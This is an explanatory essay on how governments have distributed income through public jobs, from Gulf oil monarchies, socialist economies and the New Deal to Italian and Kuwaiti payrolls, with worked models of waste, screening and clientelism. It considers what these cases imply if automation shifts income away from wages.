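# Public-Sector Employment as Income Distribution, and Its Lessons for Mass Automation

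## What does it mean to distribute income through public jobs?

A government distributes income through public jobs when it hires people, or pays them more than the post requires, partly to give them money. Governments ordinarily hire because they need work done, as when a hospital is short of nurses, but a government hiring to distribute income starts with the people and then finds tasks for them. Several oil monarchies on the Persian Gulf have run their civil services this way for decades. The socialist economies of the twentieth century kept almost every adult of working age in a job, and the United States hired millions of unemployed people under the New Deal during the Great Depression. These cases are relevant to AI because automation may shift income from wages to the owners of machines, and governments would then need another way to get income to people.

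A state with income to share can pay cash, hold down prices or hire people. The simplest way to pay cash is a citizen dividend, an equal and unconditional payment to every citizen or resident. Alaska pays one each year from a fund built on oil revenue. With price subsidies, the state sells fuel, power or bread below the market price. Households benefit in proportion to what they buy, so a family with three cars gains more from a fuel subsidy than a family with none. With hiring, the state distributes the money as salaries. Recipients have to turn up, the state gets some work in return, and people without a public job get nothing.

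### Rent and the rentier state

Much of the money that states have shared in this way is economic rent, which *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) defines as returns above what is necessary to induce an activity. Suppose a barrel of oil costs 15 dollars to find and pump, including an ordinary return for the investors, and sells for 70. The other 55 dollars are rent. A government can take them without discouraging anyone from pumping, whereas a tax on the investors' ordinary return would discourage investment.

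A rentier state lives mainly on rents from abroad rather than on taxing its own people's work. The economist Beblawi (1987) gave the term its current definition in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, which sets four conditions. First, because every economy contains some rent, rent must predominate, which Beblawi admits is a matter of judgment. Second, the rent must come from abroad. A landlord class that lives off its country's farmers depends on a productive economy at home, whereas oil sold to foreigners can support a country with hardly any other production. Third, only a few people take part in generating the income, while the majority distribute or use it. A country that lives on tourism does not qualify, because most of its people work for the money. Fourth, the government must be the main recipient of the rent.

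According to Beblawi, oil brought in more than 90 percent of government revenue and at least 95 percent of export earnings in the Arab oil states of the 1980s. It accounted for 60 to 80 percent of gross domestic product but employed only 2 to 3 percent of the labor force. In most countries people get an income by taking part in production, but where so few workers produce most of the output, nearly everyone else depends on what the government passes on. The political scientist Giacomo Luciani called such states "allocative", as opposed to "productive".

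Public jobs were one of several ways Gulf states distributed income. In the early 1950s Kuwait's ruler, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim, had the state buy land from prominent families at prices that bore little relation to the market, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates later copied the method. Public jobs reached more people than these purchases, which benefited only those who owned land. Beblawi describes the government as the "ultimate employer", because any citizen without a business or a private job could seek a government post and usually get one. He also reports that civil servants tended to see their main duty as being present in the office during working hours.

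Beblawi also thought that such an economy creates a "rentier mentality", in which people stop connecting reward with work and risk. This is an assumption of the theory, not a measured finding, and it does not fit salaried jobs neatly. Employees still work for a month before they are paid, but their pay is less closely tied to what they produce.

### What a job costs compared with a cash payment

The transfer component of a public wage is whatever the state pays above the worker's reservation wage, the lowest pay at which that person will take a given job. The reservation wage depends on the worker's alternatives, such as other work, time at home, or a benefit that stops once they are paid for work. The transfer component is a kind of rent, since the worker would have taken the job without it.

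The public wage premium is how much more a public job pays than a comparable private one. It differs from the transfer component whenever hours, security or effort differ between the sectors. Suppose a clerk could earn 1,200 dollars a month in a private firm but would accept a ministry post at 1,000 because the hours are shorter. If the ministry pays 1,500, the premium is 300 and the transfer component is 500.

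Now let *w* be the wage, *r* the reservation wage and *v* the value of what the worker adds in the public job. The state pays *w* and the public gets *v*, so the net cost is *w* − *v*. Adding and subtracting *r* splits that cost in two:

$$w - v = (w - r) + (r - v)$$

The worker gains *w* − *r*. The rest of the net cost, *r* − *v*, is waste, the value of the worker's time elsewhere minus what it produces in the public job. Suppose the clerk on 1,500, with a reservation wage of 1,000, adds 600 a month to the ministry's output. The net cost is 900, of which 500 is the clerk's gain and 400 is waste. The waste is 400 because the private firm loses 1,200 of work (if its pay matches what the clerk produced), while the clerk enjoys shorter hours worth 200 and the ministry gains 600. If the clerk stayed at the firm and received 500 in cash, the clerk would be just as well off, at a cost of 500 instead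 of 900.

The waste does not depend on the wage. If the clerk's pay rises to 2,000, the net cost rises to 1,400, but the extra 500 all goes to the clerk and the waste stays at 400. If the pay falls to 1,000, the clerk gains nothing and the whole net cost of 400 is waste. Very high public salaries may be unfair or unaffordable, but with the same person in the same post they only increase the transfer. If the pay were still 1,500 but the work were worth 1,200 to the public, the clerk would gain 500 at a net cost of 300, leaving a surplus of 200 instead of waste. On this arithmetic, a job is better than cash whenever *v* exceeds *r*, whatever the pay.

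### Measuring r and v

The split holds for any three numbers, but *r* − *v* is waste only if *r* measures what the worker's time is worth elsewhere, and often it does not. Suppose the worker is unemployed, and $400 of the $1,000 reservation wage only makes up for a state benefit that would stop on hiring. Society loses nothing when the benefit stops, because the treasury saves the $400 that the worker loses. The worker's time is therefore worth $600, and since the job also yields $600, nothing is wasted. Taxes on private wages can make *r* too low, because the worker counts only the take-home pay given up, while the country also loses the tax.

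For people without a firm job offer, *r* is partly a matter of odds. Ravallion (1998), in *Appraising Workfare Programs*, worked out the expected gain for someone who joins a workfare scheme, meaning one that gives aid only in return for work. Let *W* be the program wage and *W\** the market wage, *P\** the chance of finding other work without the program and *P* the chance of finding it while enrolled. The expected net gain is then

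$$NW = (1-P)W - (P^* - P)W^*$$

In Ravallion's stylized middle-income country, the program pays 200 dollars a month, and full-time workers in the poorest tenth of households earn 330 dollars on average. If a participant would have a 30 percent chance of finding such work but the program leaves no time to search, the participant gives up 99 dollars in expected earnings, for a net gain of 101 dollars. If the participant can search as much as before, the expected net gain is 140 dollars. The gain is the full 200 dollars only if no other work is available, with or without the program, which Ravallion finds hard to believe even in a slump. These calculations include only money; a full reservation wage would also include the value of free time.

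Field estimates are far from both extremes. *Is Workfare Cost-Effective against Poverty in a Poor Labor-Surplus Economy?* (Murgai, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2013) cites earlier studies in which participants gave up income worth 25 percent of their program earnings in Maharashtra, India, and 50 percent in Argentina. So *r* is above zero for poor people in places with high unemployment, though it can be far below the market wage.

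The value of the work, *v*, is harder still to observe, because most public services have no price. National statisticians generally value government output at what it cost to produce, so an idle clerk paid 1,500 dollars adds 1,500 dollars to measured output, and the accounts don't show the waste. Estimating *v* therefore requires looking at what the office, farm or road crew produced.

Comparing public works with cash also means counting the cost of materials and supervisors, and of posts that go to people the program did not mean to help. With these costs counted, Ravallion estimated that a one-dollar gain to the poor, including benefits from the roads and drains that the workers built, cost about 2.50 dollars in two stylized programs. A one-dollar gain in immediate earnings alone cost 50 to 100 percent more. These figures compare government spending with only the poor's gains, so they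 are not directly comparable with the clerk's 900 dollars for a gain of 500.

An equal cash payment to everyone also goes largely to people who are not poor, whereas hard work at low pay attracts mainly people with no better option. Murgai and colleagues tested whether this screening made public jobs more effective than cash at reducing poverty in Bihar, one of India's poorest states. They surveyed households in 150 villages about the government's rural employment scheme and asked participants what they would have earned without it. For the same budget, the scheme reduced poverty less than an equal payment to every person would have, so screening alone did not make up for the forgone earnings. The comparison makes the severe assumption that what the workers built had no value, and it reflects a scheme that often paid less than the stipulated wage.

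Working can also be valuable in itself. The formula already includes some of this value, because a person who expects to enjoy a job will accept less pay, which lowers *r*. It leaves out benefits that workers fail to foresee and benefits to other people. Citing earlier work by Korinek and Juelfs, Korinek and Lockwood argue that tying transfers to work is desirable only if a job brings good effects that people do not weigh in their own decisions, such as structure in daily life, social ties or political stability. Without such effects, people are better off receiving the money and choosing freely whether to work. Political effects can also be the government's main reason for hiring, and a ruler who values a loyal civil service may consider the 400 dollars of waste worth spending.

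### Three families of cases

The three historical families differ in almost every term of this calculation.

| | Source of the money | Who is entitled | Permanent or temporary | Pay compared with private pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf monarchies | Oil and gas exports | Citizens, but not the migrants who do most private work | Permanent, usually for a career | Well above it for most citizens |
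| Socialist economies | Output of state enterprises, with the state covering losses | Nearly every adult of working age, often with a duty to work | Permanent | Little private pay to compare with; the state set wages |
| New Deal work programs | Federal taxes and borrowing | Unemployed people, mostly those who qualified for relief | Temporary | Usually below a full month's private earnings |

In the Gulf, the transfer component is large and easy to see. The New Arab's *The case for an Arabian Universal Basic Income* puts the gap between public and private pay for Kuwaiti citizens at about 1,400 dollars a month. The New Deal programs paid much less and hired people who had few other offers, so *r* was low, which did much to limit waste. The formula is hardest to apply to the socialist case, because when the state employs nearly everyone and sets nearly every wage, no outside market shows what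 a worker's time is worth elsewhere. Waste has to be inferred by comparing how many people a factory kept with how many it needed.

### Why automation raises the question

The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. For the United States, FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) measures it as labor compensation divided by the sector's output in current dollars. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reported a record low. In the third quarter, the share was 1.6 percent lower than a year earlier, according to FRED. These figures alone do not show how much of the fall is due to AI.

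If the labor share keeps falling, wages will distribute less of what the economy produces, and taxes on wages will raise less relative to output. But ITIF, a Washington think tank, expects displaced workers to find other jobs and considers a lasting collapse of the labor share highly unlikely (*AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, 2026). Even if the share does fall, the strain on budgets depends on what governments choose to provide. In the European scenario of *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), automation raises value added by 12 percent, yet the deficit grows if public services expand with demand. If services stay fixed in real terms, the deficit shrinks by 1.5 percentage points of value added. A state that taxes the new income must still choose how to distribute it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026)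 expects wages gradually to lose their place as the main means of distributing income. It surveys basic income, shared ownership of capital, permits for robots and computing power, and a range of taxes, but not public employment. A government could also spend the same revenue on public salaries, and whether that would waste more or less than it did in the past depends on how automation changes *r* and *v*.

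## Why would a government hand out jobs when it could hand out money?

Hiring the ministry clerk cost 900 dollars a month, but 500 dollars in cash would have helped the clerk just as much. Governments have often hired people on terms like these anyway, and economists have four main explanations. Taxpayers might reject an open transfer, politicians might want a hold over the people they help, households might need a steadier income, and officials might be unable to tell who is poor.

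### Hiding the transfer

Economists have disagreed about whether politicians would choose a wasteful way to favor a group. The Chicago school holds that political competition pushes them toward efficient transfers. The Virginia school replies that voters are too poorly informed for competition to have this effect, so politicians prefer "sneaky" methods. Coate and Morris (1995), in *On The Form Of Transfers To Special Interests*, showed that politicians can end up choosing such methods even when voters are fully rational. Voters in their model do not know whether a policy is needed, or whether a politician serves the public or a special interest. A politician who sends cash to a favored group reveals that he serves a special interest. Spending on something the public might need is safer, because an honest politician would sometimes do the same.

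*Redistributive Public Employment* (Alesina, Baqir and Easterly, 2000) applied this idea to hiring. Suppose voters in a rich region would reject a tax to subsidize a poor one. The government instead hires teachers and places most of them in the poor region. Voters in the rich region are unsure how many teachers the schools need, so they may accept this disguised subsidy, but only while the posts look useful.

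Their evidence comes from American cities, where municipal employment was significantly higher in places with more income inequality and ethnic fragmentation. That fits the model, but it could have other causes. An unequal city may need more police officers and social workers, and ethnic groups may compete openly for city jobs.

### The public payroll in southern Italy

In Italy in the mid-1990s, the unemployment rate was 21 percent in the South and under 7 percent in the North. About 22 percent of employed southerners worked for the government, compared with 12 percent in the North. Public pay was nearly the same across the country, although living costs and private wages were lower in the South.

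Alesina, Danninger and Rostagno (2001), in *Redistribution Through Public Employment*, asked what the southern public payroll would have cost on northern standards. Let *Q* be the share of southern public posts above the northern benchmark, and *P* the share of southern public pay above its benchmark. The subsidy, as a share of the South's public wage bill, is then

$$Q + (1-Q)P$$

The first term counts the whole wage of every surplus post. The second counts only the excess pay in the posts that remain.

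To estimate *Q*, they first calculated how many public employees the South would have if it had as many per resident as the North. By that measure, 20 percent of southern posts were surplus. Using the North's ratio of public employees to economic output instead raised the figure to 55 percent. They also estimated how public employment varied across northern provinces with income, age structure, urbanization and the size of the service sector, then applied the result to the South, which put the surplus at 38 to 43 percent.

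For *P*, they found that prices in northern and southern cities had diverged by about 14 percent since 1947. They also found that public employees earned about 25 percent more than private service workers in the South but only 7 percent more in the North, a difference of roughly 18 points. With *Q* at 0.41 and *P* at 0.145, the middle of their ranges, the subsidy is 0.41 + 0.59 × 0.145, or about half the wage bill. Their estimates of the subsidy range from 30 to 65 percent.

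The range is wide because it depends on how many public employees a poor region ought to have. Tying staff to output would give poor regions fewer teachers per child. Secondary-school classes were about the same size in the North and the South, so some of the "surplus" gave southern children the staffing that northern children already had. Other jobs are harder to defend. The post office employed about 180 people per 100,000 letters and parcels in the North and nearly 1,800 in the South.

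The subsidy also does not equal what southern workers gained. The formula assumes that a surplus post produces nothing (*v* = 0) and counts its full wage, which includes both the worker's gain and the waste. The estimate measures the size of the transfer but does not show why politicians made it. Alesina and colleagues acknowledge that uniform pay may be a by-product of central budgeting and national union bargaining, but they suspect a political motive because no government tried to vary public pay by region.

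### A hold over the recipient

No court will enforce a deal between a politician and a voter to trade money for a vote, so each side needs a reason to keep it. If the politician pays first, the voter can take the money and vote for someone else. If the voter moves first, the politician may not pay. In *The Political Economy of Clientelism*, Verdier and Robinson argue that public jobs solve this problem because a job is "credible, excludable and reversible". It goes to one person and not to the neighbor who supports the other party. The politician can also take it back, and the holder may lose it if the politician falls, so the holder has a reason to keep the politician in power. Opponents also benefit from a new road, which remains after the election, and from an equal cash payment to every citizen.

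However, politicians could restrict a monthly stipend to loyal supporters and withdraw it just as easily as a job. Control therefore explains why politicians choose the recipients, but it doesn't fully explain why the recipients have to work. Politicians may require work to disguise the favor, since a salary looks like ordinary administration and a stipend for supporters looks like a bribe.

Job security is a second difficulty. The 1999 working-paper version of *Redistribution Through Public Employment* describes Italian public jobs as virtually for life. A politician who cannot dismiss employees has little hold over them beyond influence over future posts, including posts for their children. In the same survey data, the children of public employees were almost twice as likely as other people to work in the public sector. Favors could explain this, but so could inherited tastes and inside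 information.

Amodio, Chiovelli and Hohmann, in *The Employment Effects of Ethnic Politics*, provide evidence that politics affects who gets work. Using data on more than 400,000 people and 32 elections in 15 African countries, they compared ethnic groups whose party narrowly won a local seat in parliament with groups whose party narrowly lost, since such groups should otherwise have been similar. Having a politician from the group's party in parliament raised the chance of being employed by 2 to 3 percentage points. The researchers attribute the effect to dealings between politicians and traditional leaders. But they measured employment in general, not public employment, and higher employment does not show that the jobs kept anyone loyal.

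In autocracies, the ruler may care less about votes than about revolt. Ali and Elbadawi (2012), in *The Political Economy of Public Sector Employment in Resource Dependent Countries*, model a ruling elite that receives a resource rent *R* and can hire *L* of the country's *N* citizens at a fixed wage *w*. The elite assigns the jobs at random, so a citizen who stays quiet can expect *wL*/*N*. A revolt succeeds with probability *p* and shares out the rent, so a citizen who revolts can expect *pR*/*N*. The elite hires just enough people to make the two equal:

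$$\frac{L^*}{N} = \frac{p}{w}\cdot\frac{R}{N}$$

The share of citizens on the payroll therefore rises with the rent per person. Suppose the rent is 10 billion dollars a year, a revolt has a 30 percent chance of success, and public jobs pay 30,000 dollars a year. The elite must then provide 100,000 jobs, enough to employ half the citizens in a country of 200,000 but only 1 percent in a country of 10 million.

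The elite can also spend on repression, and Ali and Elbadawi expect elites to rely on it more in states with less oil per person. They compared the six Gulf monarchies with the more populous Arab oil states for 2000 to 2007. After adjusting for prices, the median public wage bill per person was about 6,000 dollars in the Gulf, 15 times the figure for the populous states. On a scale from 0 (most repressive) to 8 (least repressive), the median Gulf state scored 6.1 and the median populous state 2.8.

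These comparisons fit the theory, but the model does not explain why the elite pays salaries instead of handing out cash. Nobody in the model produces anything, and citizens without a public job have no income, so the same total paid in cash would prevent revolt equally well. To explain the choice of salaries, the paper relies on the disguise argument. The model is more useful for explaining how much rent a ruler shares than how the ruler shares it.

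### Insurance against foreign shocks

Rodrik (2000), in *What Drives Public Employment in Developing Countries?*, offers a more benign explanation, that governments hire people because public pay is safe. In a country that depends on copper exports, a private job might pay 1,400 dollars a month when copper prices are high and 600 when they are low, so a household with two private jobs earns 2,800 or 1,200. If one earner moves to a public job at a steady 900, the household earns 2,300 or 1,500. Its average income falls by 100 dollars, but it has 300 more in the bad months, and a household close to poverty may well prefer that. Neighbors can't provide the same protection, because their incomes fall with copper prices too.

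Rodrik showed that countries more exposed to external risk have higher government employment, and that their government consumption has grown faster. Rodrik had earlier found in *Why Do More Open Economies Have Bigger Governments?* (1998) that more open economies have larger governments, most clearly where the prices of exports relative to imports are most volatile. If foreign trade only brought in more money to hand out, there would be no particular reason for volatility to matter.

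*What Determines the Size of Public Employment?* (Herrera and Munoz, 2019) later narrowed the claim, finding that openness to trade goes with more public employment in low- and middle-income countries but less in high-income ones. This would make sense if public jobs substituted for unemployment insurance, which poorer governments often cannot run well.

The insurance works only if the government can keep paying in bad years. A state that depends on copper or oil loses revenue just when private incomes fall, so it must have savings or be able to borrow. Oil exporters also complicate the statistics, because their oil sales alone make them very open to trade. Ali and Elbadawi call the mechanism behind these countries' public payrolls "entirely different" from insurance. A correlation between openness and public employment cannot show which explanation is right for them.

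### Screening out people who are better off

The explanations so far concern politics or risk. A government that only wanted to end poverty as cheaply as possible might also require work in exchange for aid if it could not tell who was poor. Besley and Coate (1992), in *Workfare versus Welfare*, worked out when this saves money. They assumed that the public work itself produces nothing of value, so any benefit has to come from its effect on who applies.

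Suppose the poverty line is 1,000 dollars a month and two people each work 160 hours. One earns 5 dollars an hour, or 800 a month, and needs another 200 to reach the line. The other earns 15 dollars an hour, or 2,400 a month. The government can't see their wages or their earnings. If it offers 200 dollars in cash, both apply, and the government pays 400.

Now the government offers 300 dollars for 20 hours of public work. The poorer worker gives up 20 hours of private work, which lowers their private earnings to 700 dollars, and the benefit brings their income to 1,000. The better-off worker would lose 300 dollars of earnings to collect 300, so they have no reason to apply. The government pays 300 dollars instead of 400, because it saves 200 by keeping the better-off worker out and spends an extra 100 to replace the poorer worker's lost earnings.

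The saving disappears if the two workers' wages are close. Suppose the better-off worker earns 7 dollars an hour, or 1,120 a month. Requiring 20 hours of work no longer deters this person, who would lose only 140 dollars in private pay. The government has to require 100 hours and pay 700 dollars. The poorer worker then earns 300 privately and again ends up with 1,000. The government still saves the 200 dollars it would have given the better-off worker, but it now spends 500 replacing the poorer worker's lost earnings, so it pays 700 dollars in total, compared with 400 for cash.

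Besley and Coate give a general condition. Let *γ* be the poor's share of the target population, and let *a<sub>L</sub>* and *a<sub>H</sub>* be the hourly wages of the poor and the better-off. Workfare is sure to be cheaper if

$$a_L < (1-\gamma)\,a_H$$

With wages of 5 and 15 dollars, workfare costs less than cash as long as fewer than two-thirds of the people are poor. If three out of ten people are poor, workfare costs 900 dollars and cash costs 2,000. If nine are poor, workfare costs 2,700 dollars and cash still costs 2,000.

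The case for screening is weaker where the government can observe earnings. Better-off people must then cut back on private work to pass as poor, which may be enough to deter them without a work test. Screening also fails poor people who cannot work, unless officials can identify them and help them separately. Even where earnings are hard to check, the savings from screening may be too small to justify it, as they were in Bihar.

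A work requirement might also discourage people from becoming poor. The argument is that people's early choices, such as how hard they work at school, affect their later wages, and that making relief unpleasant preserves the reward for effort that generous relief would reduce. England's Poor Law of 1834 was based on this reasoning. It put paupers in workhouses, where conditions were meant to be worse than those of the lowest-paid laborer.

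Besley and Coate show that a mild work requirement deters nobody. People move some of their hours from private to public work, for the same income and effort, and the government pays more. To have any effect, the requirement must exceed the hours that poor people would otherwise have worked, and the cheapest version demands as much work as they will accept before refusing aid. The argument also assumes that the government cares only about recipients' incomes. If it wanted to guarantee them a minimum level of well-being, it would have to pay them extra for the hardship of the required work.

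### Which explanation fits which cases

The control explanation fits the Gulf monarchies best, though with reservations, because their governments collect a lot of oil rent per citizen. Disguise explains less there, since oil revenue covers most of the cost and citizens generally regard a government job as their right. Screening doesn't explain these jobs at all, because their high pay and easy hours attract people who are already well off.

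Screening is more plausible for the New Deal programs, given their low pay. The programs also protected households from a slump, as the insurance argument would predict, although the slump did not come only from abroad. The explanations fit the socialist economies least well. Insurance and screening both assume a private labor market alongside the public one, and these countries had little of one. Control could still work in a different form, because a state that is almost the only employer can punish people with a worse job even if it guarantees them some job.

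The explanations also lead to different predictions for a country where most people need the income. If governments use jobs to disguise transfers, a democracy should no longer need to, since the majority could vote for the money openly. The disguise would survive only if the people who pay could still block an open transfer. If jobs serve as insurance against swings in income, there is no particular reason to prefer them once the government can pay reliable benefits, and a lasting fall in wages calls for replacing lost income rather than smoothing it.

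Whether screening saves money depends on what happens to wages. If most people are poor but still have some private work to give up, a work requirement costs more than it saves. If their private earnings fall to almost nothing, they lose little by taking public work, so the requirement may still be cheaper than giving everyone cash. But the saving shrinks when there are fewer better-off people, and the requirement involves a great many hours of useless work. Deterrence would fail altogether if effort early in life no longer improved a person's chances of earning a living.

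By contrast, a government that wanted control over people would have more reason to choose jobs over an equal payment to everyone when people had fewer alternatives to public work. They would lose more if they lost a public job, so whoever could take it away would have more power over them. The government would also have a reason to keep some people waiting for a job.

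## How do the Gulf states share oil income through government jobs?

In June 2026, Kuwait's workforce consisted of 495,697 citizens and 2.8 million foreigners. About 80 percent of the citizens worked for the government, while foreigners held more than 96 percent of private jobs. The count comes from Kuwait's Public Authority for Civil Information, as reported in the Kuwait Times and GPA's *[Kuwait] Public-private employment divide persists* (2026). The other Gulf monarchies divide work between citizens and migrants in a similar way, though few do so as sharply.

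Oil revenue reaches the treasury through state oil companies, and the government uses it to hire citizens into jobs with higher pay, shorter hours and more security than private firms offer. Citizens who expect to get one of these jobs turn down ordinary private work, so the firms recruit abroad. The next group of young citizens to leave school finds few private jobs that pay what they have come to expect, so they look to the government too.

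### How public pay raises the reservation wage

Suppose a Kuwaiti graduate has a private offer of 1,000 dinars a month (a dinar is worth about 3.25 dollars) and expects a ministry post at 1,400 in a year. If she would lose her place in the queue by taking the private job, waiting means giving up a year's private pay, or 12,000 dinars. The ministry post then pays 400 more a month, so she makes up the loss in 30 months and is better off for the rest of her career. To change her mind, a private firm would have to offer nearly 1,400, or more if she values the ministry's shorter hours.

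High public pay distorts *r* as a measure of waste, much as unemployment benefits do. Suppose a worker would not accept less than 1,350 dinars but would produce only 900 dinars of output at a private firm. If she joins the ministry, the country loses 900 dinars of private output, so using 1,350 for *r* would overstate the waste by 450 dinars and understate the transfer by the same amount.

Over time, public hiring can also lower what citizens could produce in private firms. If ministries promote people by years of service and reward a diploma in any subject, students have little reason to choose harder courses that private employers value.

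### Migrant sponsorship

Private firms can operate without citizen workers because they can recruit from much poorer countries. Under the *kafala* (sponsorship) system, a migrant's right to live in the country depends on a particular employer or other local sponsor. In the system's strict form, migrants need their sponsor's consent to change jobs. Several Gulf governments have relaxed the rules to differing degrees.

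Open recruitment holds migrants' wages down by keeping starting pay close to what will persuade someone to leave home. Sponsorship keeps wages down after arrival, because workers who cannot easily move to a better-paying firm have little bargaining power. In October 2026, Kuwait's interior minister urged employers to pay foreign staff on time and show compassion, because living costs had risen and these workers' wages had not, according to Arab Times' *Interior Minister* (2026).

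If a migrant will do a job for 150 dinars a month, a citizen who wants 1,350 would have to be nine times as productive to be worth hiring. Citizens can compete for jobs in banking or management, but rarely for jobs in shops or on building sites. Cheap labor also gives firms less reason to buy machines.

The arrangement benefits citizens who own businesses, because low wages raise their profits. It also suits a government that wants to share oil income only among citizens, since migrants work in the private sector without gaining a claim to public jobs. Raising migrants' pay or letting them change jobs more freely would make citizens more competitive, but business owners would bear much of the cost.

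### Kuwait's wage bill

Kuwait spends a larger share of its economy on public pay than any other Gulf monarchy. Its wage bill, including allowances, was more than 31 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) in the 2024/25 budget year, according to the International Monetary Fund's staff report *Kuwait 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026). Al Majalla's *Kuwait's budget deficit shrinks without public spending cuts* uses a narrower definition and puts salaries and wages at 9.6 billion dinars, or roughly a fifth of GDP.

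Kuwait's draft budget for 2026/27 allotted 15.8 billion dinars to "salaries and similar expenses", Okaz reports. The government expected 16.3 billion dinars in total revenue, including 12.8 billion from oil, so staff costs would have taken up 97 percent of revenue. The budget leaves out the investment income of the country's sovereign wealth fund, the Kuwait Investment Authority. With that income included, the IMF estimates that the government ran a surplus of 27.7 percent of GDP in 2024/25.

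The IMF warns that the wage bill could reach 45 percent of GDP by 2050 if hiring continues at its current pace. The wage bill would have to grow about 1.5 percent a year faster than the economy for 25 years to reach that level. Over the past five years it grew by only about 15 percent, or less than 3 percent a year, before adjusting for inflation.

The number of Kuwaitis on the payroll has also barely changed. Zawya's *Kuwait's workforce grows by 3% amid expat labor surge* reports that it fell from 397,790 at the end of 2023 to 392,943 in mid-2025. A year later it was back up to 397,165. The IMF reports subdued hiring and an unusually high number of retirements in 2024. If the state also pays the retirees' pensions, they offset part of the saving on salaries.

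The projection therefore depends more on what the government does for a large generation of young people than on the recent trend. TRENDS MENA reported in 2021 that the number of working-age Kuwaitis was growing by about 2.4 percent a year. To keep employing the same share of them at that growth rate, the government would have to add about 9,500 posts a year, besides replacing everyone who retires.

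Some young Kuwaitis are looking for private-sector work instead. The Times Kuwait's *Shift in workforce trends as more Kuwaitis turn to private sector employment* reports that 7,418 citizens applied for private jobs in 2025, up from 4,642 the year before, but 14,249 of the 21,667 registered job seekers still preferred government jobs. The IMF also found that in 2024, for the first time in a decade, Kuwaitis filled more new private jobs than public ones. By Zawya's figures, however, private firms lost 4,694 Kuwaiti employees between the end of 2023 and mid-2025.

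### The size of the wage premium

The IMF estimates that government jobs pay 40 to 60 percent more than comparable private jobs. The gap in average pay appears much smaller. In June 2025, Kuwaitis earned about 15 percent more in government than in private firms, averaging 1,605 dinars a month compared with 1,401, according to The Times Kuwait.

Both figures can be right, because the average Kuwaiti in a private firm does a different job from the average civil servant. Citizens who would earn little in private firms mostly take government jobs, while those who stay in private firms include well-paid bank employees, whose salaries raise the private average. The IMF's comparison is more useful to someone choosing between similar jobs, but neither figure includes the value of the shorter hours and greater security of government work.

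Much of the premium comes from allowances. The IMF counts about 20 pay scales and 60 types of allowance, and allowances make up as much as 70 percent of some salaries. Basic pay has stayed the same for decades, while ministries set allowances with little oversight from the finance ministry or the Civil Service Commission. A ministry can therefore give its staff a raise without changing the official pay scale.

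The public gets less for this money than it might expect. Kuwait trails its Gulf neighbors in education and in the IMF's measure of government effectiveness, which reflects perceptions of public services and the civil service. Its pay system rewards length of service over performance. But poor results do not show that every government job is unnecessary, since a badly managed school may still need all its teachers.

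In January 2026, Kuwait's Civil Service Council approved amendments that link allowances and other benefits to performance. The IMF also wants the government to hire no more people than retire and to raise pay more slowly than prices rise until the premium shrinks. These changes would reduce the premium gradually without cutting anyone's salary in dinars. Young citizens would bear much of the burden, because they would find fewer openings and start on pay that buys less than their parents' did.

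### Oil income and productivity across countries

Kuwait is an extreme case of a pattern common to countries with very large oil or gas incomes per person. In 2011, eleven developing countries had oil or gas rents above $3,000 per person, seven of them in the Middle East. The ten with employment data averaged more than two citizens in public-sector jobs for every one in the private sector. Elsewhere, there is usually one public-sector worker for every four or five in the private sector.

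These countries have also done badly on labor productivity, measured as output per member of the labor force. Across a wider group of countries, each additional $1,000 of rent per person was associated with a productivity loss of about 2.6 percent between 1990 and 2010. For a country with $20,000 of rent per person, the predicted loss is about 40 percent. Adjusting for investment and secondary-school enrollment hardly changes the estimate.

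The figures support the account of how public jobs and cheap migrant labor hold back productivity, but they don't prove it. The calculation relates productivity to oil income, not to public employment, so it cannot separate the effect of public jobs from the effects of other factors, such as cheap energy or the migrants themselves. The relationship also disappears after excluding the countries with the highest rents, so it depends on a few unusual economies.

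Migration alone can lower average productivity without making any worker less productive. Suppose 100 workers each produce 100 dollars of output a day, and 100 migrants then arrive who each produce 40. Average output falls to 70 dollars, even though total output rises from 10,000 to 14,000. In the cross-country data, the link between oil income and lower productivity is no longer statistically significant after controlling for the migrant share of the population. Migration may be how oil income lowers productivity, or oil income and migration may simply occur in the same places.

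Trinidad and Tobago offers limited evidence for the migration explanation. It was the only country in the high-rent group that did not rely heavily on migrants, and the only one where productivity improved substantially. A larger share of its citizens was in the labor force than in the richest Gulf states. However, Trinidad differs from the Gulf in many other ways, and one exception cannot show which differences mattered.

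### Quotas and wage support

Governments can move citizens into private work by making public jobs less attractive, as the IMF recommends for Kuwait, or by changing what private firms pay and whom they hire. Saudi Arabia has relied heavily on hiring quotas. Its Nitaqat program, introduced in 2011, requires each private firm to employ a minimum share of Saudis, set by the firm's industry and size. Firms that fall short have a harder time getting permits for foreign staff.

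Suppose a firm employs 100 migrants at 500 dollars a month each and must give a fifth of its jobs to Saudis, who cost 1,500 each. If 20 Saudis replace 20 migrants and do the same work, the monthly wage bill rises from 50,000 to 70,000 dollars. The extra 20,000 works like a tax on the firm that goes to its Saudi staff. The transfer no longer appears in the government's budget, but customers may pay for it through higher prices, and some firms may shrink or close.

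Firms can also meet a quota with sham jobs. If this firm keeps its 100 migrants and pays 25 Saudis 600 dollars each to be on the payroll but stay at home, a fifth of its staff are Saudi and the wage bill is only 65,000 dollars. Employment figures would rise although nobody was doing any more work. Inspections can limit this, but an inspector may find it hard to tell a sham job from an undemanding one.

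The number of Saudis in private jobs grew by 5.8 percent in 2025, according to Jadwa's *Saudi Labor Market Update* (2026). Saudi unemployment ended the year at 7.2 percent, down from 7.5 percent in the third quarter. But the share of Saudis working or looking for work fell from 51.1 to 49.5 percent over the year, and people who stop looking no longer count as unemployed. The figures do not show how many of the new jobs were due to quotas.

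The United Arab Emirates combines hiring targets for larger firms with monthly top-ups for Emiratis who take private jobs. A top-up can cost the state much less than a public post. If a firm offers 900 dollars and a citizen wants 1,200, the state pays 300, and the firm has a reason to make sure it gets 900 dollars' worth of work. But some recipients would have taken private jobs anyway. If 60 out of 100 would have, the state spends 30,000 dollars to bring 40 more people into private jobs, or 750 dollars each.

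Oman has moved further than Kuwait toward private employment. By June 2026, 441,737 Omanis had private jobs, 48,775 more than worked for the government, according to People Matters' *Oman's private sector drives Omani employment growth as jobs rise 8.6%*. Private firms employed about 53 percent of the citizens working in the two sectors. Oman has less oil income per citizen than Kuwait, so its government was less able to offer everyone a generous government job.

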